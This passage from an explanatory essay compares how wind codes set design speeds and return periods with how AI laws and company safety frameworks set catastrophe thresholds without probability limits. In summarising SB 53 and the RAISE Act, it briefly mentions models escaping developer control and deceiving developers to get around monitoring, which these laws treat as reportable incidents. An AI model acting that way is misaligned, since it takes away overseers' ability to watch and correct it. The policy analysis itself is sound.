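Even a correctly labeled average can miss the worst of a storm if it is recorded too rarely. Most anemometers are at airports and, under WMO standards, report the mean speed and strongest gust over a 10-minute period once every hour or half-hour. The main international archive holds these reports from more than 35,000 stations, but nothing from the 50 minutes between hourly reports or the 20 minutes between half-hourly ones.

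Cook measured how much this matters, using about 20 years of data from 642 well-exposed American airports whose stations report a two-minute mean every minute. He removed hurricanes and thunderstorm gusts, leaving the large storms that usually set design winds in Europe, and calculated running 10-minute means. He then kept only one mean every 10, 30, 60 or 180 minutes, as if the stations had reported only that often, and estimated the 50-year wind from those. He repeated the hourly test with each of the 60 possible starting minutes so that the result would not depend on which one he chose.

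The fewer the readings, the lower the estimate. These are the corrections needed to recover the 50-year speed that the minute-by-minute record gives:

| Time between readings | Increase needed in speed | Resulting increase in load |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 5.0% | 10% |
| 1 hour | 7.2% | 15% |
| 3 hours | 11.3% | 24% |

If mean speeds follow the relation that Zhou and Fong use for gusts, a "50-year" wind estimated from hourly readings is about a 26-year wind. Even back-to-back 10-minute averages give a maximum about 2% too low, because the worst 10 minutes of a storm usually straddle two of them.

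Twenty years is a short record for estimating a 50-year wind, so Cook also simulated 1,000-year series of wind at one-minute steps. This let him vary how long the wind's "memory" lasts. In some climates a strong wind tends to stay strong for many hours, so a reading taken up to an hour late still comes close to the peak. In others the wind changes faster and the reading misses more. He fitted one equation to all the results:

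f = 1 + 0.3773 × λ^(−0.3184) × ln(1 + 0.144Δ) × (1.355 − 0.2595 ln(ln R))

The correction factor f multiplies the estimated speed. Δ is the sampling interval divided by the averaging time, λ is the length of the wind's memory divided by the averaging time, and R is the return period in years. For 10-minute means read once an hour, Δ is 6. With a memory of 22 hours, typical of Britain, the equation gives a correction of 5% for a 50-year return period. With the 10 hours typical of the United States, it gives 6%, slightly less than the 7.2% in the real data. Cook suspects that his filtering missed some brief, heat-driven winds in the warmer states.

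No single correction will therefore work worldwide, which helps explain why earlier studies disagreed. One of them also compared winds averaged over different time windows. In 2015 Gibbons and colleagues reported that the standard archive overstated 50-year hourly winds at eight American stations by 8% to 38%. Cook points out that the archive's figures were 10-minute means, which should be higher than hourly means. This explains part of the gap, but not the largest differences.

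His corrections matter most for codes that use 10-minute means, such as the Eurocode. They do not apply directly to American design gusts, because most of those gusts come from thunderstorms and hurricanes, which he had removed from the data.

### The year and the service life

A design wind combines a very short window with a very long one. The gust lasts three seconds, while the probability refers to a year. In principle, a committee could state the chance per three-second window instead. Seven hundred years contain about 7 billion of those, so the number would be tiny, and nobody could turn it into a yearly risk by simple multiplication. Gusts cluster in storms, and a three-second window that follows a violent gust is far more dangerous than one on a calm morning. A year takes in every season and usually many storms, which makes it much closer to a fair sample. (The same difficulty arises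 when someone counts AI risk per query.)

The service life matters most when it is unusually short, as it is for a half-built frame. Zhou and Fong calculate that designing such a frame for the 70-year wind, about 0.82 times the ordinary design speed, would give it the same 7% chance of exceedance over five years as the finished building has over its service life. The American guideline, ASCE 37, uses a factor of 0.9 for construction lasting two to five years. That factor corresponds to roughly a 200-year wind, which lowers the chance of a stronger wind over five years to about 2.5%. The guideline's committee has discussed printing the equivalent return period next to the factor so that engineers can see the risk they are accepting.

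Splitting time into short windows can also hide a risk. Suppose a contractor puts up ten buildings one after another, each taking five years and each designed to withstand a 70-year wind while under construction. Each project has a 7% chance of meeting a stronger wind. Over the 50 years, the contractor has about a 50% chance of meeting one on at least one site. The limit protects each frame as intended, but it doesn't cap the total risk to the contractor or the city.

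### When the hazard is rising

A yearly limit and a lifetime limit are interchangeable only while the climate is stable.

Suppose the yearly chance of exceeding any given wind speed doubles steadily over a building's 50 years. An engineer can keep the lifetime chance at 7% by choosing a design wind whose yearly chance starts at about 1 in 1,050 and ends at about 1 in 525. People who use the building in its last years then face a higher yearly risk than the old limit of 1 in 700 allowed. To stay within that limit even in the final year, the engineer has to choose a stronger wind, with a yearly chance that starts at 1 in 1,400. This lowers the lifetime chance to about 5% but makes the building cost more.

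Hintermaier and Lin estimated how much the two approaches differ on the American Gulf and Atlantic coasts. Too few hurricanes have hit any one county to show how rare its worst winds are, so the study used simulated ones. The model scatters weak storms across the oceans, lets most die out, steers the survivors with large-scale winds and calculates how strong they become. The researchers had 1,000 to 1,500 simulated years for each of two climates, that of 1984–2015 and a projection for 2070–2100. The projection used eight climate models and assumed a high-emissions scenario, SSP5-8.5.

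For each county, they fitted a statistical curve to the highest winds in each climate. They then shifted the curve in a straight line from the first climate in 2000 to the second in 2100, which gave every year its own probabilities. Winds from other kinds of storm stayed constant. The lifetime exceedance probability for a building that stands m years is then

p = 1 − N^m × H₁ × H₂ × … × H_m

where N is the chance that a year passes without any other storm exceeding the design speed, and H₁ to H_m are the chances that no hurricane does so in each successive year. They looked for the speed that brings p back to the value the current standard implies. For comparison, they also found the speed that keeps the old yearly limit in the most dangerous year of the building's life. For coastal counties, the average increases over a design wind that ignores climate change were:

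| Building | Keeping the lifetime limit | Keeping the yearly limit in the worst year |
|---|---|---|
| Built in 2000 to last 50 years | 6% | about 11% |
| Built in 2030 to last 50 years | 12% | about 17% |

For the building from 2030, the lifetime limit means designing for about 25% more wind load, and the yearly limit about 37% more. These are averages, and some places would need much larger changes. Along much of the Gulf coast, design speeds would need to rise by 30% to 40% under the lifetime limit, and in many places by up to 50% under the yearly limit.

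Hintermaier and Lin also estimated what would happen if the standard did not change. A category III building should have about a 4% chance of meeting a wind above its design speed in 70 years. For one built in 2030, the chance would exceed 40% in many places on the Gulf coast, especially in South Florida. In 54% of coastal counties, such a building would have the protection of category I at best. Depending on the category (II to IV), lifetime and building date, buildings would fall at least two categories short in 25% to 66% of coastal counties.

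These figures are based on a pessimistic emissions scenario, and lower emissions should bring smaller increases. One of the study's simplifications lowers the estimates, because it treats the climate projected for 2070–2100 as if it arrived only in 2100. The simulated storms also gave present-day design winds 5% to 7% below the official ones on average, so Hintermaier and Lin measured every increase against their simulated present-day winds. They warn against relying on the result for any single county. An earlier study by Esmaeili and Barbato, which used a different storm model and a comparable emissions scenario, found larger increases, about 25% on the coast by 2060. Much of the difference between the two studies is in the Northeast.

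A lifetime limit is attractive because it keeps the total risk over a building's life where the committee originally set it, without requiring a design that treats every year as the worst one. But this only works if the building is demolished on schedule. Hintermaier and Lin note that American designers often do not consider service life at all, and that most structures are assumed to function for 50 to 75 years. If a building designed for 50 years is kept for 70, the calculation leaves out its last two decades, when the hazard is highest. When the hazard is rising, the code also has to give the window's dates as well as its length, since two identical offices on the same street, one finished in 2000 and the other in 2030, need different design winds.

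## What do AI laws and company frameworks set as thresholds today?

For an office block, New York City's wind code specifies a quantity, a level, a probability, the period that probability covers, and a consequence if the design falls short. AI laws and company safety frameworks usually specify the quantity, the level and some kind of consequence. But none of the main laws or the leading companies' 2025 frameworks limits the probability of harm, so none has to specify a period over which to measure it.

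Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). An amendment signed in March 2026 finalized New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legal briefing *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois has a similar law that takes effect on the same day, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). In Europe, the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The European Commission could start enforcing them a year later, according to the timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

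Developers also publish their own frameworks, which describe the abilities they consider dangerous and how they will respond to them. In the fullest comparison, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded twelve of these for the nonprofit SaferAI. The company rows below describe 2025 versions, with dates from Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). Anthropic replaced its version in February 2026, and the other companies may have revised theirs too.

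| Rule | What it measures | Level | Limit on probability | Period | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City wind code, ordinary office | Three-second gust | 117 mph | 1 in 700 | One year | A weaker design fails |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act, definition of catastrophe | People killed or seriously injured, or property damage | More than 50 people or $1 billion | None | None | Developers must plan for such incidents and report them |
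| SB 53 and RAISE Act, models covered | Training computation | More than 10^26 operations | None | None | The law applies |
| EU AI Act | Training computation | More than 10^25 operations | None | None | Extra safety duties apply |
| EU Code of Practice | Mainly capabilities | Each provider sets its own | None | None | Add safeguards and reassess |
| Anthropic (May 2025) | Capabilities | Tiers described in words | None | None | Stronger safeguards, or a pause in training |
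| OpenAI (April 2025) | Capabilities, including the pace of AI progress | "High" and "Critical" | None | "Several months", for pace only | Safeguards at High, a halt in development at Critical |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Capabilities | "Critical Capability Levels" | None | None | Recommended security and possible limits on use |
| Meta (July 2025) | Whether a model uniquely enables a listed catastrophe | Tiers described in words | None | None | Development stops if safeguards fail |
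| xAI (August 2025) | Harm from misuse | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion | None | None | xAI "may" shut the system down temporarily |

### How big, but not how often

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to a "single incident" that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escaped the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the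 final New York text, has the same definition and numbers.

An earlier draft of California's SB 53 set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 did the same, according to Route Fifty's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* (2025). Lowering the figure to 50 in both states brought smaller disasters under the laws, but the legislators still did not specify how likely a disaster of any size is allowed to be.

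Suppose one company has a 1-in-100 chance each year of causing an incident that kills 60 people, and another has a 1-in-100,000 chance. Over 50 years, the chance of at least one such incident is 39% for the first company and 0.05% for the second. Either company's incident would cross California's threshold, so the 50-person figure doesn't distinguish between them. A court might decide that the second company's risk is too small to be "material", but the law gives no number for that. New York's wind code would have the same gap if it specified a gust of 117 mph without a return period. A gust that strong is rare in New York and much more common in South Florida, so an engineer couldn't tell from the speed alone how much risk a design leaves.

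The figure in SB 53 defines the kind of disaster developers must plan for, so it is more like a wind code's risk category than its design wind. But the American wind standard gives each category a return period, while California leaves the equivalent step to the companies. Any frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish its own thresholds for judging whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and must follow its own framework.

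The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this approach by arguing that AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow, so compulsory transparency is the right place to start. That is a good argument against writing a particular test or amount of computation into law. California's legislators seem to have expected their computation figure to go out of date, because they told a state department to review the definition of a frontier model every year. They did not ask it to review the definition of a catastrophe. The argument is weaker against a limit on the probability of harm, because new technology can make such a limit harder or easier to meet but doesn't change how much risk people will accept.

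### How long is a single incident?

The term "single incident" helps determine which harms are added together, somewhat as averaging time determines how much of the wind record goes into a gust speed. If an AI system, acting without human oversight, committed 2,000 frauds over a year and stole $1 million each time, the total loss would be $2 billion. That is twice the $1 billion threshold if the whole campaign counts as one incident, but no fraud comes near the threshold if each counts separately. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act defines how close together in time, or how closely connected, harms must be to count as one incident. New York's new AI office can make rules under the RAISE Act, so it may be able to settle the question in that state.

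The threshold for reporting is much lower than the threshold for catastrophe. If a developer loses control of a model and even one person is hurt, that is a "critical safety incident". It is also an incident if a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, as long as this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Developers have 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours in New York, or 24 hours in either state if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. California will publish anonymised summaries every year from 2027, and New York from 2028. These could become the first official yearly counts of serious AI incidents, though only of those that developers notice and report.

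California's SB 53 and New York's law penalize developers for failing to publish or report, making misleading statements, or departing from their own frameworks. The penalties are up to $1 million per violation in California and up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York. A developer does not break SB 53 merely because its model contributes to 60 deaths. Similarly, an owner whose building met the wind code has not violated it if a 5,000-year wind knocks the building down. But the engineer at least had to design for a wind that a public committee chose.

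### Europe's measurable tiers

The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations is a tenth of the American figure, so it covers smaller models. Crossing it is legal but brings extra duties. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that the Commission can also apply those duties to a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it.

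Providers can show that they are meeting these duties by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). It sets out a cycle for providers to complete at least once before they put a model on the market. The provider identifies the large-scale risks the model could pose, analyses each one and decides whether it is acceptable. If a risk isn't acceptable, the provider adds safeguards and repeats the cycle. The provider also has to decide whether to go ahead with the model.

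Measure 4.1 governs how providers decide what is acceptable. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, it calls for "clear and measurable thresholds" for each risk and an explanation of how they guide the decision. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* adds that providers must define risk tiers in advance, in terms of what a model can do, so that they cannot simply decide at launch that a new ability is fine.

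However, a measurable tier need not involve a probability of harm. A provider could set a tier at a score of 80% on a virology test. Anyone with the test could check this, but the score would not measure the chance that someone uses the model to start an epidemic. The EU's AI Act does define risk in terms of both the probability and the severity of harm, and the Code requires providers to estimate each risk. But providers write and justify their own criteria for what is acceptable, so two companies could accept very different chances of the same disaster and both follow the Code.

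The Code also calls for providers to forecast when they expect to have a model that passes the highest tier any of their models has reached, and the forecast can be a probability distribution. Such a distribution would give the chance that a dangerous ability arrives by, say, next June, but not the yearly chance of harm once the ability exists. Providers must also review their frameworks at least every 12 months, but the Code doesn't require them to estimate risk over that or any other fixed period.

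### The numbers in company frameworks

The few harm figures in the company frameworks differ widely. OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI used more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but only for misuse such as terrorism. It gave no equivalent figure for a model that escapes control. An AI-assisted attack that killed 80 people would be a catastrophe under California law but fall below xAI's figure and far below OpenAI's. Meta listed the outcomes it wanted to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud, without giving figures. Google DeepMind tied its thresholds to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining either part of the phrase.

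OpenAI's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research is the closest to what a wind engineer would write. A model would cross it by producing a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. The requirement to sustain the pace resembles an averaging time, since it stops one unusually quick release from counting. But "several months" is imprecise. Three months at five times the 2024 pace would yield 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate, while nine months would yield almost four years' worth. OpenAI also gave no probability that such a model would cause harm.

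Some companies specified how often they would test their models, which corresponds to a sampling interval. Naver, a South Korean technology company, planned to evaluate its models every three months or whenever performance had increased sixfold. Anthropic set intervals in both time and computation, and Stelling and colleagues gave it full marks for this. Seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on the same question. If a company tests rarely, a model can pass a capability threshold long before anyone notices, much as an hourly weather report can miss the worst ten minutes of a storm.

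Companies can also change their own thresholds. A draft of xAI's framework set specific capability limits. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's limits for cyberattack skills, and the final framework, published the following month, no longer included them. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a competitor had already built an equally dangerous model without them, and OpenAI had a similar clause. Anthropic reasoned that its model would then add little to the total risk. This may be true for one company at one moment, but if every company reasons this way, nothing limits the total. Wind codes have no similar exception that lets a builder use thinner beams when a neighboring building has them.

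### What the grading study counted

Stelling and colleagues scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and how it organises its decisions, and these four areas count equally. Each criterion gets a score from 0% (no mention) to 100% (an exemplary commitment), and a firm promise scores higher than a phrase like "we may consider". Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the highest score on every criterion would have scored 54%.

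The results on risk tolerance, the greatest risk a company is willing to accept, were especially poor:

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the framework set a risk tolerance (all parts combined)? | Meta 22%, OpenAI 16%, xAI 13%; almost all others below 10% |
| Does it describe a tolerance at least in words? | Meta 75%; eight of the twelve at 25% or more |
| Does it combine severity with a probability? | Nobody above 10% |
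| Does it set numerical targets for safeguards against misuse? | Nobody above 10% |

Even a score of 10% took very little to earn. Meta earned it on the probability question by saying it hoped that sharing its approach would encourage research on quantifying risks. OpenAI earned it by giving numbers for severe harm, although it did not state what chance of such harm it would accept. None of the companies described a process for setting a tolerance, and almost all scored zero on seeking outside guidance. By contrast, the committee that wrote America's load rules in 1980 published its targets and the existing designs it had based them on.

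The study measured whether a framework contains a commitment, but could not show whether the commitment is good or whether the company keeps it, so a careful company with a thin document would score badly. The criteria are deliberately demanding for such a young industry, and the grading involves judgment. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch, which looked at more than the frameworks, gave DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that finished third. These are reasons to give the ranking little weight, but they matter less for the finding on probability, because anyone can check whether a public document contains such a number.

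The form of Stelling and colleagues' probability question can also be criticized. They looked for a tolerance expressed as severity multiplied by probability, which treats a 1-in-100 chance of 100 deaths as equal to a 1-in-10,000 chance of 10,000 deaths, since both come to one expected death. Wind codes avoid this by setting a separate probability for each class of consequence.

### Why developers prefer capability thresholds

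The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by several leading developers, makes the developers' case for capability thresholds in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). The brief describes these thresholds as a compromise between something easy to measure and something that matters.

Better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed to train dangerous systems. A threshold based on computation can therefore miss small models with harmful abilities and waste evaluators' time on large harmless ones. The Forum would use such a threshold only as a first filter.

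Limits on the probability and size of harm relate most directly to what society cares about, and the Forum acknowledges that such limits work in aviation. But aviation regulators have long records to draw on and deal with well-understood kinds of failure. AI developers have little history, may face new kinds of failure, and would have to predict how millions of people will use or misuse a model. The Forum adds that choosing an acceptable level of harm involves value judgments that developers should not make alone.

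Developers can test capabilities now. If a model can give clear instructions for making a deadly, contagious virus, a company can reasonably add safeguards without knowing the exact chance of an attack. The Forum concedes that capability tests can miss how people will use a model after release, and that risk thresholds could become a better basis for decisions if reliable ways to estimate risk appear.

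This is a strong case for using capabilities in everyday decisions, and building codes likewise spare engineers from working with probabilities. But a code's load factors are already tied to a target probability, and AI companies have not shown a similar link. Stelling and colleagues found that none had demonstrated in advance that its capability thresholds and safeguards together would keep the remaining risk below a stated tolerance. A company that states no tolerance still accepts some level of risk through the safeguards it chooses, but outsiders cannot easily see that level or notice when it rises. A committee trying to establish the link would face the Forum's data problem, because it would have to estimate how much a given ability raises the chance of a disaster.

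## Can society accept a stated residual risk of AI catastrophe, as it does for buildings?

Any safety rule that lets an activity go ahead leaves some risk of disaster. The American national load standard sets a target failure probability of about 3 in 100,000 a year for an ordinary structural part. In *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, published by MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, a former ExxonMobil risk assessor writes that no major lab appears to have released a concrete estimate of the residual risk from its work.

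### The case for stating a number

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, made an early, detailed case for AI risk thresholds. At a summit in Seoul that year, 16 companies had promised to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable. They could base these on risk estimates, model capabilities or other measures, and companies were mostly choosing capabilities.

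The main argument for a risk threshold is that it limits harm to society directly rather than through a proxy. It also uses the same units for different dangers. Suppose a company's cyberattack threshold leaves a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of 1,000 deaths, while its biology threshold leaves a 1-in-100,000 yearly chance of the same toll. The company is probably spending its safety budget badly, but it can't see this while it measures one danger by hacking tests and the other by virology tests. Koessler and colleagues concede that the company could find the mismatch from risk estimates without setting a risk threshold.

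Unlike an estimate alone, a limit set in advance commits the company to act on the result and stops managers from deciding afterwards that whatever number came out is acceptable. It also leaves the company free to choose its safeguards, so the rule doesn't lock in today's methods. The drawback is that regulators have to check each company's estimate, which takes time and expertise.

Koessler and colleagues consider the unreliability of those estimates the strongest argument against their own proposal. They also take seriously the objection that a general-purpose technology has countless effects its maker can't foresee or control. They reply that courts already face this problem and don't hold people liable for everything they help to cause. For example, a regulator could count deaths from an attack that a model assisted but leave out harm to workers who lose their jobs to AI.

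They therefore advise companies to use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, and to rely on the capability thresholds for everyday decisions. To do this, a company would choose the acceptable risk, work out how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed that limit.

In an invented example, a regulator allows a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of a biological attack that kills more than 1,000 people. Analysts think that ten groups a year would attempt such an attack, with almost no chance of success unaided. They think a model that could correct the groups' laboratory mistakes would give each a 1-in-50,000 chance, for a total of 1 in 5,000, twice the limit. The ability to correct those mistakes therefore becomes a capability threshold. A company whose model has this ability must add safeguards that keep at least half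 of the groups from using the model.

The company's testers would only have to check for the skill, much as an engineer checks a beam without calculating its chance of failure. US nuclear regulators already work somewhat like this, using safety goals to judge whether power plants need new requirements. But Koessler and colleagues want the risk limit to inform decisions, not settle them, at least until estimates improve. A company that exceeded the limit might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests. That is weaker than a building code, which does not allow a design that fails the check to be built as drawn.

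### The limits people have proposed

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, has said that humanity would accept an extinction risk closer to 1 in 100 million per year, in line with the background risk from asteroids, according to PC Gamer. NDTV reports that he has also asked governments to set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) gives a much looser limit for a much smaller disaster, as an example of how a company might word its own. The MIRI article borrows a standard from the physicist Arthur Compton, who decided he would leave the Manhattan Project if the chance of an atomic bomb igniting the atmosphere was above 3 in a million.

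The table lists these alongside limits from other fields. Koessler and colleagues report the aviation and nuclear figures, and the MIRI article reports the refinery and spaceflight figures.

| Activity | Limit | Counted per | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, Russell's suggestion | 1 in 100 million | Year | Human extinction |
| AI, example wording from 2025 | 1 in 10 | Year | A language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure |
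| Atomic bomb, Compton | 3 in 1 million | One-off | The atmosphere ignites |
| Ordinary US building | 3 in 100,000 | Year, for each structural part | Gradual failure with local damage |
| US aviation | 1 in 1 billion | Flight-hour | A failure that prevents safe flight and landing |
| UK nuclear power | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000, broadly acceptable below 1 in 1 million | Plant-year | Death of a member of the public |
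| Well-run US refinery | Roughly 1 in 10,000 | Year, for each source of risk | One death |
| NASA crewed spaceflight | 1 in 270 | Mission | Death of the crew |

The probabilities in these rows aren't directly comparable because the events and units differ. The aviation limit is by far the lowest probability, but it covers only one hour of flight. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* converts it to one catastrophe in 114,155 plane-years, assuming the plane flies continuously.

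How strict a limit is also depends on how many dangers it covers. American launch regulators once set separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast, then replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. The total rose only from 90 to 100 in a million, though the new figure looks more than three times looser. AI companies mostly judge each danger separately, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, and seldom say how they would add the dangers up. Ten dangers, each held to 1 in 10,000 a year, would together come to about 1 in 1,000 a year.

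### Which practice should AI copy?

Frontier AI has no accepted designs like the ones America's load committee calibrated against, so a regulator would have to find another basis for setting an acceptable level of risk.

Most regulators appear to have copied their risk limits from other industries or countries, according to Koessler and colleagues. For the risk to one individual, many have settled on 1 in a million a year. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the limits Koessler and colleagues cite range from 1 in a million a year to 1 in 100 billion. British rules for transporting dangerous substances treat a 1-in-a-million yearly chance of such an accident as acceptable, while Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels treat a 1-in-a-billion yearly chance as unacceptable. An AI regulator that wanted to copy an existing limit would therefore have to choose among very different ones.

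The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and Britain's AI Security Institute brought nuclear and aviation specialists together with AI developers to discuss this at the AI Action Summit. The OECD's summary of the talks, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, has a section headed "Beware the analogy". Some participants, like the Frontier Model Forum, pointed to AI's short record of accidents. Others replied that the nuclear industry was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. That is a good reason not to wait for a long record before choosing a limit, but it doesn't show that anyone could tell whether a company had met the limit. That depends on whether the probability of catastrophe can be estimated at all.

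The expert survey by Schuett and colleagues asked about borrowing directly. In September and October 2024 they invited 379 people, 268 from the OECD's network of AI specialists and 111 researchers from outside it, and 166 took part. Participants rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) and could skip any of them. Between 117 and 131 people answered each of these:

| Statement | Average score |
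|---|---|
| Base AI risk limits on expert opinion | 0.63 |
| Base them on limits in other industries, adapted to AI | 0.61 |
| Base them on an analysis of costs and benefits | 0.59 |
| Base them on the risks people accept in daily life, such as driving | −0.02 |
| Limits from other industries might not apply to AI | 0.82 |

The experts mildly favoured borrowing limits and agreed a little more strongly that borrowed limits might not apply. Both can be true, because a limit that doesn't apply as it stands may still be worth adapting. But the top three methods were nearly tied, so the survey doesn't help a regulator much in choosing between them. The sample was also small and not random, and the experts were never asked whether thresholds were a good idea, which may have nudged them towards favouring thresholds.

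Koessler and colleagues suspect that AI will need its own cost-benefit analysis, because no other industry offers comparable benefits. Shipping regulators have used revenue to measure benefit in a similar analysis. They calculated airline revenue per death and applied the same ratio to ships. Revenue would be a poor measure of AI's benefits, since a scientific discovery can be worth far more to the world than it earns the company that made it.

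### Thirty small losses or one total loss

Suppose a country has a million ordinary buildings and, as a simplification, that the target of 3 failures in 100,000 a year applies to each building as a whole. The country should expect 30 failures a year and, if failures are independent, between 20 and 41 in about 95% of years. An insurer can set premiums for losses this predictable. If each failure costs $10 million, the average yearly cost is $300 million, or $300 per building. Investigators can also study the wreckage, and a committee can use their findings to correct the code.

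Building failures aren't fully independent. A hurricane can damage thousands of buildings in a night, which is why insurers in Florida need much larger reserves than this sum suggests. But the rest of the country is undamaged and can pay for the losses.

If the same annual risk of 3 in 100,000 applied to an AI failure that would kill everyone, the expected loss would be 240,000 deaths a year, given a population of 8 billion. Nearly every year would bring no deaths, but one year might bring 8 billion. No insurer could spread that loss, and nobody would be left to revise the rule. Over 50 years, the risk comes to 0.15%. At that level of risk, the owner of an office block will probably be fine and the city almost certainly will be, but for the AI failure, 0.15% is the chance that everyone dies.

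This is a strong objection to copying the building target, but it doesn't rule out stating a target for AI. When Compton faced a harm that nobody could undo, he chose a very small acceptable probability and checked the physics against it. Koessler and colleagues likewise recommend a wider margin of safety for harms that are larger and harder to reverse.

Smaller AI disasters look more like building failures. Societies already insure against and recover from events at the low end of California's definition of catastrophe. But even these smaller AI risks are harder to pool than they seem, because all copies of a model share the same flaws and could fail together, whereas buildings have different builders and parts.

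### How quickly should the limit tighten?

Regulators distinguish individual risk, the yearly chance that a particular person dies, from societal risk, the chance of one event with many deaths. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) stresses this distinction in its criticism of AI thresholds. The distinction matters for extinction risk. If AI had a 1-in-a-million yearly chance of killing everyone, each person's yearly risk of dying that way would also be 1 in a million. Many regulators would accept that risk for an individual, so a limit on individual risk alone would allow this chance of extinction.

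Limits on societal risk get stricter as the death toll rises. One approach keeps the expected number of deaths constant, so an accident ten times as deadly has to be ten times as rare. US federal guidelines for dams do this over part of their range, and Dutch flood standards also require lower probabilities for deadlier floods. The Dutch nuclear rule tightens faster. It allows a yearly probability of 10^−5 / N² for an accident that kills 10 × N people, so one ten times as deadly has to be a hundred times as rare.

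The table starts both approaches at the Dutch limit for ten deaths and extends them to the whole human population, far beyond anything their authors had in mind:

| Deaths in one event | Yearly limit with constant expected deaths | Yearly limit under the Dutch nuclear formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 billion |
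| 8 billion | 1 in 80 trillion | About 1 in 6 × 10^22 |

The bottom row is useless as a rule. Its milder figure, once in 80 trillion years, is several thousand times the age of the universe, and no evidence about an AI system could support it. Russell's limit of 1 in 100 million a year is about 800,000 times looser and still allows an expected 80 deaths a year. His comparison with asteroids at least ties his limit to a risk humanity already lives with.

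A building can kill only the people in and around it, so the American building standard can stop at category IV, where the limit for a gradual, local failure is six times stricter than for an ordinary office. California's threshold of "more than 50 people" has no upper bound. If a law attached one probability to it, the same limit would cover an explosion that kills 60 and a pandemic that kills a billion. A workable rule would need several bands of severity, each with its own probability, which is how many regulators already limit deaths. For bands up to a few thousand deaths, a committee could borrow limits from dams and nuclear plants, although these differ widely and it would have to choose among them. For extinction, it would find little precedent except Compton's private standard.

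### Consent

Astronauts know that NASA tolerates a 1-in-270 chance of losing the crew, and they choose to fly, but nobody has asked the public whether it accepts the risk from AI. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) reports that in September 2026 millions of people discovered that AI researchers routinely discuss extinction odds of 10% or 20%. A resignation post by Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, prompted the discovery. It accused the leading labs of "gambling with our lives". Russell had made the same complaint that February. Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, quotes him calling it "a total dereliction of duty" for governments to let companies take such a gamble.

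Office workers never agreed to the target of 3 in 100,000 either. Their consent is indirect. A committee publishes the target, an elected government adopts the code, and the people who bear the risk also benefit from using the building. Koessler and colleagues suggest similar routes for AI, such as public consultation, which the US nuclear regulator used when it set its safety goals. They acknowledge that risk thresholds tend to favour overall welfare over individual rights, though a regulator can partly correct for this. American oil and gas sites, for instance, must meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons.

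The experts in the survey clearly rejected letting AI companies set thresholds alone (−1.43) and leaned against letting governments do so alone (−0.42). They preferred panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and the people affected (1.08).

None of this fully answers Russell. A city's building code covers buildings in that city, while an AI disaster could kill people in countries that had no say in the rule. Publishing a limit wouldn't mean those people had consented to it, but it would give their governments a figure to object to, which they don't have while companies accept the risk in private.

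### False precision

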